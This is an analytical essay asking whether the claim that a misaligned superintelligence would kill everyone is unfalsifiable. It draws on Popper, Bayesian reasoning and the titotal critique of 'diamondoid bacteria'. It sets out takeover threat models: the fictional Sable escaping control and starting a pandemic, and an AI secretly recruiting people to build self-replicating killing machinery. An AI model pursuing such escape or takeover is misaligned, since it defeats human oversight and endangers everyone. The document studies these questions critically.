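# Is the AI extinction argument unfalsifiable if it names no method of killing?

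## The extinction argument and the step critics say is blank

The extinction argument is that a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill all humans if anyone built one. A superintelligence is an AI that is far better than all humans at nearly every mental task, and an AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its makers, or humanity, want. No such system exists yet. Some of the argument's most forceful proponents decline to predict how a superintelligence would kill anyone, and critics object that nobody can test a prediction that leaves out its central event.

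Both positions came up at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, said in a six-minute talk that he expected humanity to end up facing something smarter than itself that did not want what humans want. He said he could not predict exactly how the conflict would go. Chris Anderson, the head of TED and the session's host, then asked him to describe one or two possibilities anyway.

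Yudkowsky began by explaining why the request was hard to meet. He compared it to guessing the moves of a stronger chess program, and then to sending the design for an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. People there might manage to build the machine, but they would still be surprised when cold air came out, because it uses a relation between temperature and pressure that they had not discovered. He then suggested extreme powers of persuasion, engineered organisms, and artificial machinery sturdier than anything in biology, and said he would be harder to follow the further he went in this direction. Anderson took him to mean that these were possibilities but that his real guess was something more devious. Yudkowsky answered that the AIs would certainly be smarter than he was, and the conversation moved on to why an AI would want to kill everyone. He had given Anderson some possibilities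 but had not forecast which method an AI would use. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) reported much the same position, that the risk is high even if nobody knows exactly how extinction would happen.

### The argument in three steps

Writers divide the extinction argument in different ways, but most versions contain these steps:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
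2. It has goals that human survival obstructs.
3. It has some route to killing everyone.

*The Problem*, an introduction that MIRI put on its website in February 2025, covers all the steps. For the first, it points out that the leading AI companies are openly trying to build AI that can do anything a human can, and that computers have seldom stayed at human level for long once they reached it. Many proponents do not need this step, because they argue only that if someone builds superintelligence, the rest follows. A reader who thinks superintelligence is centuries away can still ask whether that conditional is true.

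The case for the second step rests on how developers make modern AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals in directly, and MIRI's researchers expect the resulting goals to differ from the ones developers intended. They add that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals. Humans live on resources an AI could use for something else, and they might build a second superintelligence to compete with the first. The AI would not have to hate people to kill them. In one of MIRI's cases, people die as a side effect when waste heat from fast-growing industry makes the planet uninhabitable.

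The third step is the one critics call blank. A route here means a physical way an AI could kill or disable humanity, such as an engineered pandemic. The step requires only the some-route claim, which is that at least one workable route would be open to a superintelligence, whether or not anyone can name it.

Proponents do give reasons to think some route exists, but these concern the abilities of the two sides rather than the weapon. MIRI's researchers ask the reader to imagine, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In a week, each would do about two hundred years of thinking. The researchers concede that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time, but they still expect the advantage to be decisive, as it would be for a modern army against one from the eleventh century.

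How much the step has to establish depends on the definition of superintelligence. MIRI's researchers define it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military capacity. Under that definition, a superintelligence is superior in a conflict by definition, so the argument has to be about whether such an AI can exist. The definition given at the start of this section mentions only mental tasks. It leaves open whether being far better at thinking brings with it a physical means of killing eight billion people, and critics focus on that question.

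The fullest recent statement of the whole argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published in 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Its middle part follows Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developer's control, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares use Sable to make their abstract argument concrete, and they say in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They argue for the some-route claim earlier, in a chapter titled "We'd Lose" (*Resources for Chapter 6*).

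Reviewers of the book have disagreed about this step. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls it the strongest part of the book's case, comparing human plans to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning a cookie raid. The review instead doubts other premises, such as whether a superintelligence must have long-term goals of its own. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats the step as unsettled. Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that tighter security, constant monitoring by other AI systems, or the slowness of laboratory work might stop a misaligned AI.

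Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, examined this step by itself. In Scientific American in May 2025, he described a project that started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. This hypothesis is close to a denial of the some-route claim, but it is about what people can describe, and the some-route claim also covers routes that a superintelligence could take and nobody has described.

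### Why proponents leave the method out

Proponents give at least three reasons for not naming the method, often together, which makes them easy to mistake for a single reason.

One reason the argument names no method is that nobody can foresee which one a superintelligence would use. On the book's website, under *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the smarter an AI is, the harder its exact actions are to predict and the easier it is to predict that it will get what it is after. Michael Nielsen (2023) makes a related point in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. If a human can describe a pathway to extinction in detail, then by definition finding it did not take superhuman intelligence, so any detailed route a proponent supplies falls short of what the argument is about. Nielsen does think some limits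 on what a superintelligence could do are known now, since even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics.

Another reason is that a good answer would be dangerous to publish. Working instructions for mass killing are one of the clearest examples of an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Nielsen writes that the most direct way to make a strong case for extinction risk is to describe a concrete pathway, but each improvement in the description also helps anyone who wants to follow it. Nielsen reports an AI investor's complaint that "the doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go bad, and sympathises with it, but says the vagueness is worth preserving.

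The remaining reason is that the method does not matter, because many would work. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a superintelligence could, if needed, prepare and attempt many approaches at once, and only one would have to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same claim about the future as a whole, arguing that when most paths lead to the same outcome, a forecaster can be more confident about the outcome than about which path will lead there.

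This last reason depends on the difference between conjunctive and disjunctive arguments. The conclusion of a conjunctive argument follows only if every one of several steps holds, while a disjunctive argument needs just one of several possibilities to hold. The chance that every step holds cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely step, and it is usually a good deal lower. For example, three steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have about a 51% chance of all holding. In a disjunctive argument, the chance that at least one possibility holds is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one.

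People who disagree about extinction often disagree about whether extinction or survival requires a long chain of events. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) includes a comment by Jack Rabuck on a four-hour interview that Yudkowsky gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Rabuck thought Patel was picturing extinction as the end of a long chain, so that humanity survives if any link breaks, while Yudkowsky was picturing survival as the end of such a chain. Patel kept asking for predictions about the path, and Yudkowsky kept answering that his reasoning let him predict the outcome but not the path to it.

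The extinction argument has three steps, and it fails if any of them fails. The third step includes the claim that the AI would have some route to killing everyone, which is true if even one route would work. A long list of possible routes can therefore greatly strengthen that step, but it doesn't support the claim that the AI would have dangerous goals.

Each reason for not naming a method also commits the proponent to something different. Someone who withholds a method because it is dangerous must know at least part of one, while someone who says no human could foresee the method has nothing to withhold. A proponent can consistently give both reasons only if the first is about methods that people can already work out and should not publish, and the second is about a better one that the AI would find. Someone who says many methods would work must give some reason to think so, even without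 describing any in full.

### What the critics object to

The critics' broadest complaint is that nobody can test the claim. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. A forecast of rain in Vancouver tomorrow is falsifiable, even if it turns out to be right, because a dry day would contradict it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book they consider the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about the AI systems that exist now, and they find none. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for a real hostile superintelligence as proof.

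Their main target, though, is the second step, whether training gives AI systems alien goals, and the evidence they discuss is the behaviour of chatbots. The complaint is somewhat different when applied to the third step. If the proponent names no method of killing, a biologist or an engineer has nothing to check, and if the claim is only about a machine that does not yet exist, it is hard to say what observation today would count against it.

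A second complaint arises when the proponent does name a route. Critics say that when they rebut an example, proponents reply that it was only an example and that another would serve as well. The best-known cases concern nanotechnology, but the same complaint can be made about the Sable story. Kraus goes through the obstacles in that story and suggests how people could make several of them harder to pass. For instance, developers could guard their models better and laboratories could tighten their own security. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of criticism in general terms under *Why did you pick this setup?*, where they write that anyone could find implausible details in any single story, that Sable's follows one route among many, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. Under *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that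 they deliberately chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario because a faster one would have seemed less plausible to readers. Both sides agree that refuting the story leaves the conclusion unchanged, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as a sign that the conclusion never depended on the story, while critics suspect that nothing could change it.

The other complaint concerns the strength of the claim. Few people would flatly deny that a superintelligence might find a way to kill everyone, but the claim that it almost certainly would is stronger. A commenter on *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a forum post about a George Eliot chapter in which machines supersede humanity, argues that it takes little evidence to accept that doom is possible. Many people assert that it is probable, the commenter adds, which takes more evidence. The commenter does not accuse anyone of switching between the two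 claims, but other critics do. They call this motte-and-bailey: advancing the stronger claim, retreating to the weaker one when challenged, and then returning to the stronger one.

Leading proponents do hold the bold version. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. The critics have to show that people who give such figures retreat to a weaker claim when questioned.

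In a live debate, switching to a new example can look like retreating to a weaker claim, because in both cases the critic makes a good objection and the proponent keeps arguing. But a proponent who drops a rebutted route to extinction, names another and still puts the probability at 90% is making the same claim. If the proponent instead answers doubts about the 90% by saying that nobody can rule extinction out, they have replaced their claim with a weaker one.

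## Why a claim that some method exists is hard to refute

The some-route claim is hard to refute because of its logical form, which has nothing to do with AI. Karl Popper, the philosopher who proposed falsifiability as the mark of science, explained why. One black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white. It also proves the statement that a black swan exists somewhere, but finding only white swans on every lake in Europe would not refute that statement, because a black one may live elsewhere.

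Lester (2005) defends Popper's account in *Falsificationism Unfalsified* but cautions that people can be wrong about what they saw, so even the report of a black swan is a conjecture that others may test. The asymmetry is logical and doesn't give anyone certainty in practice.

A statement that at least one thing of a certain kind exists is called an existential statement. The term comes from logic and is unrelated to existential risk. Popper gives an example in *Conjectures and Refutations*: there is a Latin formula that cures all diseases if someone pronounces it in the proper ritual manner. Nobody could try every formula with every way of pronouncing it, so the statement is irrefutable, though Popper thought it was false.

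### The verse that summons the devil

Popper gave a more elaborate example in an appendix to the same book (pages 248 to 250). It is the claim that there exists a finite sequence of Latin couplets such that, if someone pronounces it in an appropriate manner at a certain time and place, the Devil immediately appears. He described the Devil as a man-like creature with two small horns and one cloven hoof, so that everyone could recognize a success.

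Popper used the example to reply to the positivists, philosophers who tied science to what observation can verify. One successful recital would verify the statement about the verse, and some of Popper's positivist friends told him it was empirical but false. Popper asked how they knew it was false, since no observation could show that. He also thought it was false, but he classed it as metaphysical, so he could reject it for reasons other than observation.

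The some-route claim has the same form: there exists a course of action such that, if a superintelligence carried it out, every human would die. Both statements begin with "there exists", cover more possibilities than anyone could list, and end with what would happen if someone tried the right one. If an AI tried one method and people survived, another method might still have worked. Popper's phrase "in an appropriate manner" also means that a failed recital wouldn't refute his statement, because the recital might have been done badly, and the same could be true of a failed attempt at extinction.

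The two statements differ in how well they fit with what else we know. Popper thought it reasonable to reject the Latin cure because everything we know about diseases tells against it, and nothing we know about poetry suggests that verses summon anyone. But diseases and wars have killed enormous numbers of people, and humans have driven other species extinct. These facts don't establish the some-route claim, but they do mean that we can't dismiss it on the grounds Popper used against the verse.

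Unlike the claim that some method exists, the prediction that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone could in principle be tested by building one and seeing whether people survived. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that nobody should run this test unless they are already confident that people would survive. They add that less direct tests usually involve building powerful AI too, which would add to any risk there is.

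### Limits that make the claim testable

Popper's remedy was to limit where people have to look. Nobody can refute the statement that some pearl is ten times larger than the next largest, because it might be somewhere nobody has looked. But if the statement is that two such pearls are in this box now, anyone can check by opening the box. In *Karl Popper* (Pelle, 2019), a Philosophy Forum thread, a commenter proposed a stricter rule, that a statement is empirically meaningful only if it covers a finite range and people could in principle show it to be true or false.

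Ruling out a finite list of methods does not show that no method exists. In a RAND project he described in Scientific American, Michael Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine three threats: nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change. They asked whether an AI could use these to kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They judged that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world. They could not dismiss the other two threats, and concluded that killing everyone would be very hard but not out of the question. Dismissing all three would have refuted the claim that one of them would work, but a proponent could still have believed in a fourth.

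The project's starting hypothesis, that nobody can describe a conclusive extinction scenario, has the same form as "all swans are white". One convincing scenario would refute it. Vermeer's team was inclined to believe this refutable version of the claim, but they tried to refute it, as Popper recommends.

Adding a date makes the claim easier to refute, because it turns a claim about what exists into a claim about what people will find. Suppose a proponent predicts that by the end of 2030 a panel of biologists and engineers will have worked out, in private, a method that other experts accept as workable. If the date passes and the panel has found nothing, the prediction was wrong. The claim that some method exists would not be refuted, but a proponent who had expected the panel to succeed should be less sure of it.

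The claim is also easier to refute if it states how capable the AI is. The word "superintelligence" has no upper limit, so whenever one imagined AI fails, a more capable one might succeed. A proponent could instead specify an AI that matches the best human experts in every field and thinks a hundred times faster. That alone isn't enough, since nobody can list every method open to such an AI either. But a planning exercise could contradict the claim that this AI would produce a workable plan within a month of trying.

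Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, describes a case from astronomy in which a specific claim was refuted but a more general one was not. Mercury did not move quite as astronomers expected from Newton's theory of gravity. Some of them proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was responsible, and calculated its mass and orbit. Vulcan did not appear when it should have, so that claim was false. But the claim about Vulcan implies a weaker one, that Newton's theory can somehow account for Mercury's motion. No failed attempt could refute this weaker claim, because someone might always have overlooked an obscure application of the theory.

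In the same way, the claim that an engineered pandemic would kill everyone implies that something would, but a biologist who refutes the specific claim has not refuted the general one. Physicists eventually stopped looking for a Newtonian explanation of Mercury's motion because Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, not because they had tried every Newtonian explanation.

A well-supported theory can sometimes settle a claim that something exists without any search. Norton's example is an undiscovered chemical element between nitrogen and oxygen. Chemists would have to look everywhere and forever to exclude it by searching, but atomic physics gives a complete inventory of the possible elements, with no room for another one there. To refute the claim that some route to extinction exists in this way, a critic would need a comparable inventory of routes, or a general limit on what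 any intelligence could do to eight billion people spread over a planet. The laws of physics rule out some routes, but nobody has derived from them that every route must fail.

### What a failed search is worth

Without a theory of that kind, a critic can still argue that failed searches make the claim less likely. In Econlib's everyday example, not noticing your friend in a room is some evidence, though not proof, that your friend isn't there.

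Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a failed search should count. Here the vertical bar means "given that":

P(route exists | search fails) = P(route exists) × P(search fails | route exists) ÷ P(search fails)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that some workable route exists. A group of human experts then looks for one, with a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. In 100 such cases, a route exists in 40, and the experts find it in 20 of those. They find nothing in the other 20, or in the 60 cases where no route exists. The search therefore fails in 80 cases, and a route exists in 20 of them, so a failed search should lower the person's belief from 40% to 25%.

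Now suppose the experts would find a route only 5% of the time when one exists. They succeed in two of the 100 worlds and fail in 98, and a route exists in 38 of those 98. Their failure therefore lowers belief in a route only from 40% to about 39%.

| Chance that experts would find a real route | Chance that the search fails | Belief after a failed search (starting at 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | about 6% |
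| 50% | 80% | 25% |
| 20% | 92% | about 35% |
| 5% | 98% | about 39% |

The premise that humans are not clever enough to see the route makes failed searches nearly worthless as evidence. Proponents have arguments for that premise, including the comparison with a stronger chess player, and if they are right, they can reasonably give a failed search little weight. But the premise only justifies staying close to one's starting estimate, and doesn't show that 40% was a sensible one. Someone who began at 5% would end at about 4.8% after the same search, and someone who began at 90% would still be above 89%. If both accept the premise, searches by human experts will do almost nothing to reduce their disagreement.

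Failure to find a method can't count in favour of the claim that one exists, however weak the evidence is. Yudkowsky himself explains why in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If finding something would raise your belief, failing to find it must lower it, and the possible changes, weighted by how likely they are, must cancel out. In the 5% case, a 2% chance that the experts find a route and belief rises from 40% to 100% is exactly balanced by a 98% chance that they don't and belief falls by a little over one percentage point.

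Yudkowsky takes his example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. A bad life was treated as proof that the accused was guilty, and so was a good life, because witches were said to try to appear virtuous. A proponent of the extinction argument would make the same mistake by treating a route that experts find as evidence of danger, and their failure to find one as evidence that the AI's method will be even more devious. A proponent can consistently say that a failed search is very weak evidence against the argument, but must then also expect, before the search, that it will probably fail.

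How much repeating the search helps depends on whether the groups' chances of success are independent. If each group of experts had an independent 5% chance of finding a real route, fourteen failures in a row would lower belief to just under 25%, about as much as one failure by a group with a 50% chance. But the groups are probably not independent. Perhaps there is a 5% chance that the route is of a kind humans can understand, in which case the first competent group would find it, and a 95% chance that no human group ever would. The first failure would then lower belief to about 39%, and later failures would not lower it further. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a search failed because the experts were unlucky or because the route was beyond human understanding.

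Experts can also make the opposite mistake and accept a route that would not work. This is a serious risk here because they could only judge a route on paper. *Absence of Evidence is Evidence of Absence* (2005) sets out the general calculation, which compares the chance of finding evidence if the claim is true with the chance of finding it if the claim is false. Suppose the experts have a 50% chance of recognising a real route if one exists, and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one if none does. A failed search then lowers belief that a real route exists from 40% to about 27%, while an apparent success raises it to about 77%.

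Physicists have a related dispute about string theory, a candidate for a single theory of all the forces, which nobody has confirmed by experiment. Some of its supporters cite the difficulty of finding a promising alternative, as Dawid (2017) explains in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*. Dawid accepts that this difficulty makes the theory more likely to be viable, but insists that it is not conclusive evidence. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) locates the argument's weakness in the possibility of alternatives that nobody has thought of, and concludes that it needs support from other arguments. A critic who cites failed searches for a way for AI to cause extinction has the same problem, and probably a worse one, because physicists might eventually think of the alternatives they worry about.

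### Does unfalsifiable mean false?

Even if the extinction argument is unfalsifiable, it doesn't logically follow that it is false, although some people who call it unfalsifiable seem to mean that as a reason to disbelieve it. Before any European had seen a black swan, the statement that one existed somewhere was just as irrefutable as it is now, and it was true. If every irrefutable statement that something exists were false, then no black swan would exist, no electron would have an unusual spin, and scientists could establish general laws without looking at anything. Being irrefutable doesn't make a statement true either. Popper pointed out that determinism and indeterminism are both irrefutable, and they can't both be true.

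A claim that can't be checked now may also become checkable later. Lester discusses Copernicus, whose theory that the Earth goes round the Sun implied that the stars should appear to shift slightly during the year. Astronomers saw no shift. Copernicus replied that the stars were much farther away than people believed, which nobody could check at the time. Better instruments eventually detected the shift and showed that he was right, though his reply may have looked like an excuse. Lester counts both Copernicus's theory and its Earth-centred rival as part of science broadly conceived, even while nobody could test the differences between them.

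Kovarik and colleagues argue that extinction by AI might be in a similar position, and that there is no guarantee of better instruments. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true. Because experiments are dangerous, they ask what a theoretical model would have to contain to be informative. As an analogy, they imagine that Bob believes a rocket aimed straight at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. Nobody could test Bob's claim using a model in which the Moon is stationary.

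A model of AI risk would likewise have to include what the argument depends on. The AI would need to be able to take apart almost anything around it, some outcomes would have to represent extinction, and the AI would need a way around any restrictions, such as an action that the designers did not foresee. To represent such an action, the model would have to allow for things its designers did not know about, which is the same difficulty critics face in refuting the claim that some method exists. For a rigorous answer, experts would also have to work out the AI's best strategy and prove that it was the best. They can do this for simple games, but those leave out too much, and the real world, which has all the other features, is far too complicated.

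Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk may be "invisible to current scientific methods" whether or not it is real. They have not proved that every adequate model would be too complex, and they think researchers might split the question into smaller parts and study those with simpler models. Their argument is a good reply to someone who infers that the risk is unreal because scientists have nothing to test, but it does not support the claim that the risk is real.

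High confidence deserves more suspicion than untestability does. Testing a claim tends to expose mistakes in people's starting beliefs, so without a test, someone who starts out 95% confident stays near 95%, whether that number came from careful reasoning or from a mood. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, although insiders regularly give estimates, which they call p(doom). A proponent who puts the odds above 90% therefore needs strong arguments for that figure, and so does a critic who puts them at zero.

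Norton thinks falsifiability is the wrong test of good science. He judges science by how strongly the evidence supports it, and considers falsifiability a poor substitute because it admits some bad claims and excludes some good ones. The flat-Earth theory was easy to falsify, since sailors could measure distances in the southern oceans, but it was still crank science in the nineteenth century. Dowsing makes predictions that have repeatedly failed when tested. Meanwhile, cosmologists rely on the principle that the universe is roughly uniform on a large enough scale. If space is infinite, nobody can refute that principle, because a defender can answer any irregularity by moving to a larger scale.

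Lester follows Popper in denying that evidence can support a general theory at all, so he would reject both Norton's alternative and the calculation above, at least as a way of supporting theories. Popper also objected more specifically to assigning probabilities to existential statements. He argued that in an infinite universe the statement about the devil's verse is almost certain to be true somewhere, so its probability is one and no evidence could lower it. That objection has less force against the some-route claim, which concerns what could happen to the humans on one planet. A person can initially give that claim a probability of 40% without contradiction, then lower it after a failed search.

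Norton still treats unfalsifiability as a useful symptom. An unfalsifiable claim may be so remote from experience that no evidence bears on it, or its defenders may be making excuses to protect it from existing evidence against it. The some-route claim does not have the first problem, because it is open to evidence about what intelligence can achieve in the physical world and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Whether its defenders are making excuses depends on what they do when a critic rebuts one of their examples.

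## When a rebutted example is called a placeholder

Critics have examined Yudkowsky's example of nanotechnology, meaning machines at the scale of molecules, more closely than any other. He used it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, to illustrate his claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would not find it hard to gain overwhelming power that didn't depend on human infrastructure.

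In Yudkowsky's example, an AI with internet access pays or persuades someone to help it make some simple molecular machinery. The person doesn't know that an AI is involved. That machinery builds better machinery, which eventually makes microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at about the same moment. Yudkowsky called these machines "diamondoid bacteria" and the story his "lower-bound model" of how an AI would kill everyone.

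A lower-bound example is a route offered to show the least a superintelligence could do, not to predict what it would do. The objection that a superintelligence would choose something else therefore fails, but the objection that the machines wouldn't work is still a good one. Likewise, a coach who says an athlete can jump at least six metres is wrong if she can't reach six, but not if she usually jumps further.

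Yudkowsky also relied partly on the example. He wrote that people had analysed in some detail what nanotechnology could physically achieve, and that "those lower bounds are sufficient to carry the point". He added that critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that he heard this less often after AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Protein folding was a bad choice of obstacle, but optimists about nanotechnology have made bad forecasts too. In 1999, Yudkowsky himself guessed that it would arrive by 2010.

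### What titotal investigated

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) asked in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* how close anyone had come to building such machines. Titotal simulates nanoscale materials for a living, but warned readers that this specialism is not quite the one the article covers.

The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" had no matches in Google Scholar. The earliest use titotal found online was a Twitter post from September 2021, and nearly every later use came from Yudkowsky or someone quoting him. But scientists had worked on a related idea called diamondoid mechanosynthesis. Chemists normally mix ingredients and let the molecules bump into each other at random. In mechanosynthesis, a tool would instead hold a few atoms at its tip and press them into place. Diamondoid, a family of stiff, cage-like molecules structured like tiny pieces of diamond, looked like the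 best building material.

Eric Drexler, an engineer, had championed the idea that factories could one day work at this scale, and a group of scientists called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out in the early 2000s to build one. Its *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that might fit on a desktop, take in simple molecules such as natural gas, and make a wide range of products with every atom in its intended place. The machine could also make another nanofactory, so the first would soon lead to many more. The group hoped to assemble complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

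As far as titotal could tell, all the group's listed publications were theory or computer simulation, including about a dozen peer-reviewed articles. The ones titotal skimmed seemed sound. One simulated a single step, in which a tool places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool that small can't grip anything, so it has to bond to its cargo and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compared this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one, gluing the brick to the foundation, and ripping your hand away. In the simulations, the better of two tool designs failed four times out of five and the other failed every time. The tools would also have stuck to each other if they met. A later paper reported that the better design worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found surprising but did not feel qualified to judge.

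Only one team tried any of this in a laboratory. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had criticised the idea in detail before he joined the project. He told titotal by email that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. Without a clear image, nobody can tell whether the atoms have landed where they should. The team moved to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch, but the project did not place even a few carbon atoms on a diamond. titotal found hardly any research on diamond mechanosynthesis from after 2013.

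From this, titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology was at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all, and that successful nanofactories would probably not be made of diamondoid. AI could speed up some of the work, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why experiments had failed. Such machines would therefore be a poor choice for an enemy of humanity, at least at the time, and people would have a good chance of detecting an attempt to use them.

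These conclusions have limits, most of which titotal pointed out. Proving that a technology won't work is very hard if it breaks no law of physics. The forecast of how much AI would help covered only the next decade or so and assumed no intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve one another. Titotal offered a guess about much more advanced AI and told readers to be doubly wary of it. AI has also become far better at calculation since 2023, so titotal's view of how much it could help with the theory is out of date, though the difficulties in the laboratory are a separate question.

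### Whether the finding changes anything

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied on the day the investigation appeared. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce such machines within our lifetimes, but he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He thought that if they needed ten years or more, they would probably have better ways of taking over the world.

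Kokotajlo guessed that there was a 50% chance of some very powerful machine resembling a nanofactory, and about a 5% chance that it would be made of diamondoid. Given these numbers, ruling out diamondoid should barely lower the first estimate. Suppose the 5% is part of the 50%, and that titotal's investigation had ruled out diamondoid completely. Of 100 equally likely cases, five would disappear, and 45 of the remaining 95 would still contain another kind of nanofactory. Kokotajlo's estimate should then fall from 50% to about 47%.

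Titotal put the chance that a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory was possible even in principle at between 0% and 10%, but was more than 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria and viruses was possible if it could be made of any material. The two therefore disagreed much less about what was physically possible than about how an AI would build it. Titotal expected experiments to delay the AI, because it would have to work at a human pace in human laboratories or wait for humans to build an automated one.

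Kokotajlo answered that he hadn't assumed the work would be secret, and that a million superintelligences with an obedient nation to help them could have an automated laboratory within a couple of years. In reply, titotal asked whether a million superintelligences would cooperate, and whether nobody in the obedient nation would warn the rest of the world. If the AIs could control minds well enough to prevent that, titotal argued, it was unclear why they needed nanotechnology. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50%, and said that as far as he could tell, titotal's numbers had no better basis.

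The same investigation, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, drew a blunter reply on the forum LessWrong, where a copy was posted. A commenter objected that titotal had presented it as a response to worries about AI and then almost ignored those worries. The commenter argued that evidence about what human researchers could do in the near future did not bear on what a superintelligence could do. Titotal replied that the article investigated one method Yudkowsky had proposed and did not claim to refute the case for AI risk in general. Titotal also thought it ridiculous to call the history and difficulties of that technology irrelevant to whether an AI could use it.

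Someone else asked what could count as evidence against a superintelligence doing something, if physical difficulties did not. The first commenter replied that some physical arguments would count, provided they ruled out a large class of methods at once. We can be confident, for instance, that no AI will crash the Moon into the Earth. A chemist might similarly show that building certain molecules takes more energy than any device of that size could store. But people's ten-month struggle with diamond doesn't rule out a large class of methods.

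This standard is high but not impossible to meet. Another commenter tried to meet it by calculating that sunlight would take thousands of years to power the conversion of even 1% of the atmosphere into tiny diamond machines. A reader redid the calculation with the same figures and got about thirty years for all the carbon dioxide in the air. Others pointed out that the machines could get carbon from richer sources or might need far less of it. A general limit would be more useful to critics than a rebuttal of one design, but only if both the arithmetic and the assumptions were right.

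Other people in the thread argued about how much to lower one's confidence in an argument when its usual example fails. One of them imagined Alice, who says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. An expert then shows the boilers are sound, and Alice says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The commenter wrote that Alice may be right, but her listeners should now be somewhat less confident in her.

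An opponent said this misdescribed the case, because Alice's theory had always been that a saboteur was on board, and she mentioned the boilers only because people kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. Another commenter agreed with the opponent and imagined being 56.4% confident that the ship would sink both before and after hearing from the expert, because any change would be too small to measure.

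A good reply to this was that a failed example should count against the argument. Suppose the people who fear the saboteur pick the ten most plausible ways to sink the ship, and none of them works. That should surely reduce our confidence in their argument, so the failure of just one should presumably reduce it a little. And if Alice's side had refused to give any examples, most listeners would have believed them less. If an example made people more confident, they should lose that added confidence when it fails.

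How much confidence readers should lose in the argument when an example is rebutted depends on how the proponent chose the example. Yudkowsky said he usually used nanotechnology, and he chose it because people had analysed it in detail. Its failure would therefore count against the argument more than the failure of an example chosen at random. But titotal showed only that people have made very little progress with one version of nanotechnology, not that nanotechnology fails.

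### From "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded"

In November 2023 Yudkowsky wrote beneath Kokotajlo's comment that he broadly endorsed the reply and had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria. He explained that the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond by mechanosynthesis.

In a covalent bond, atoms share electrons. One response to Yudkowsky was that his new term was worse than the old one, because covalent bonds are the most common kind in organic chemistry and every living bacterium is full of them, so anyone who looked up "covalently bonded bacteria" would find that the phrase described ordinary bacteria.

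Yudkowsky had written that static cling holds proteins together. A second article by titotal was about this wording, and the two argued about it in the comments. As titotal explained, a protein is a long chain with strong covalent bonds along its length, and weaker forces help to hold the chain in its folded shape. It is more like a steel wire bent into a complicated shape and fixed in place with welds, glue and bits of string, so it is misleading to say that string holds it together.

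Yudkowsky doubted that a more accurate account would work for a general audience. He thought the important points were that molecular machines much stronger than anything in biology are physically possible, that evolution is poorly suited to producing them, and that they set a lower bound on a superintelligence's ability to kill people. titotal replied with a correct version only two sentences long. They still disagreed on the larger question, because titotal did not expect such machines to work in practice. Diamond is stiffer than protein, but enzymes work partly because they are flexible.

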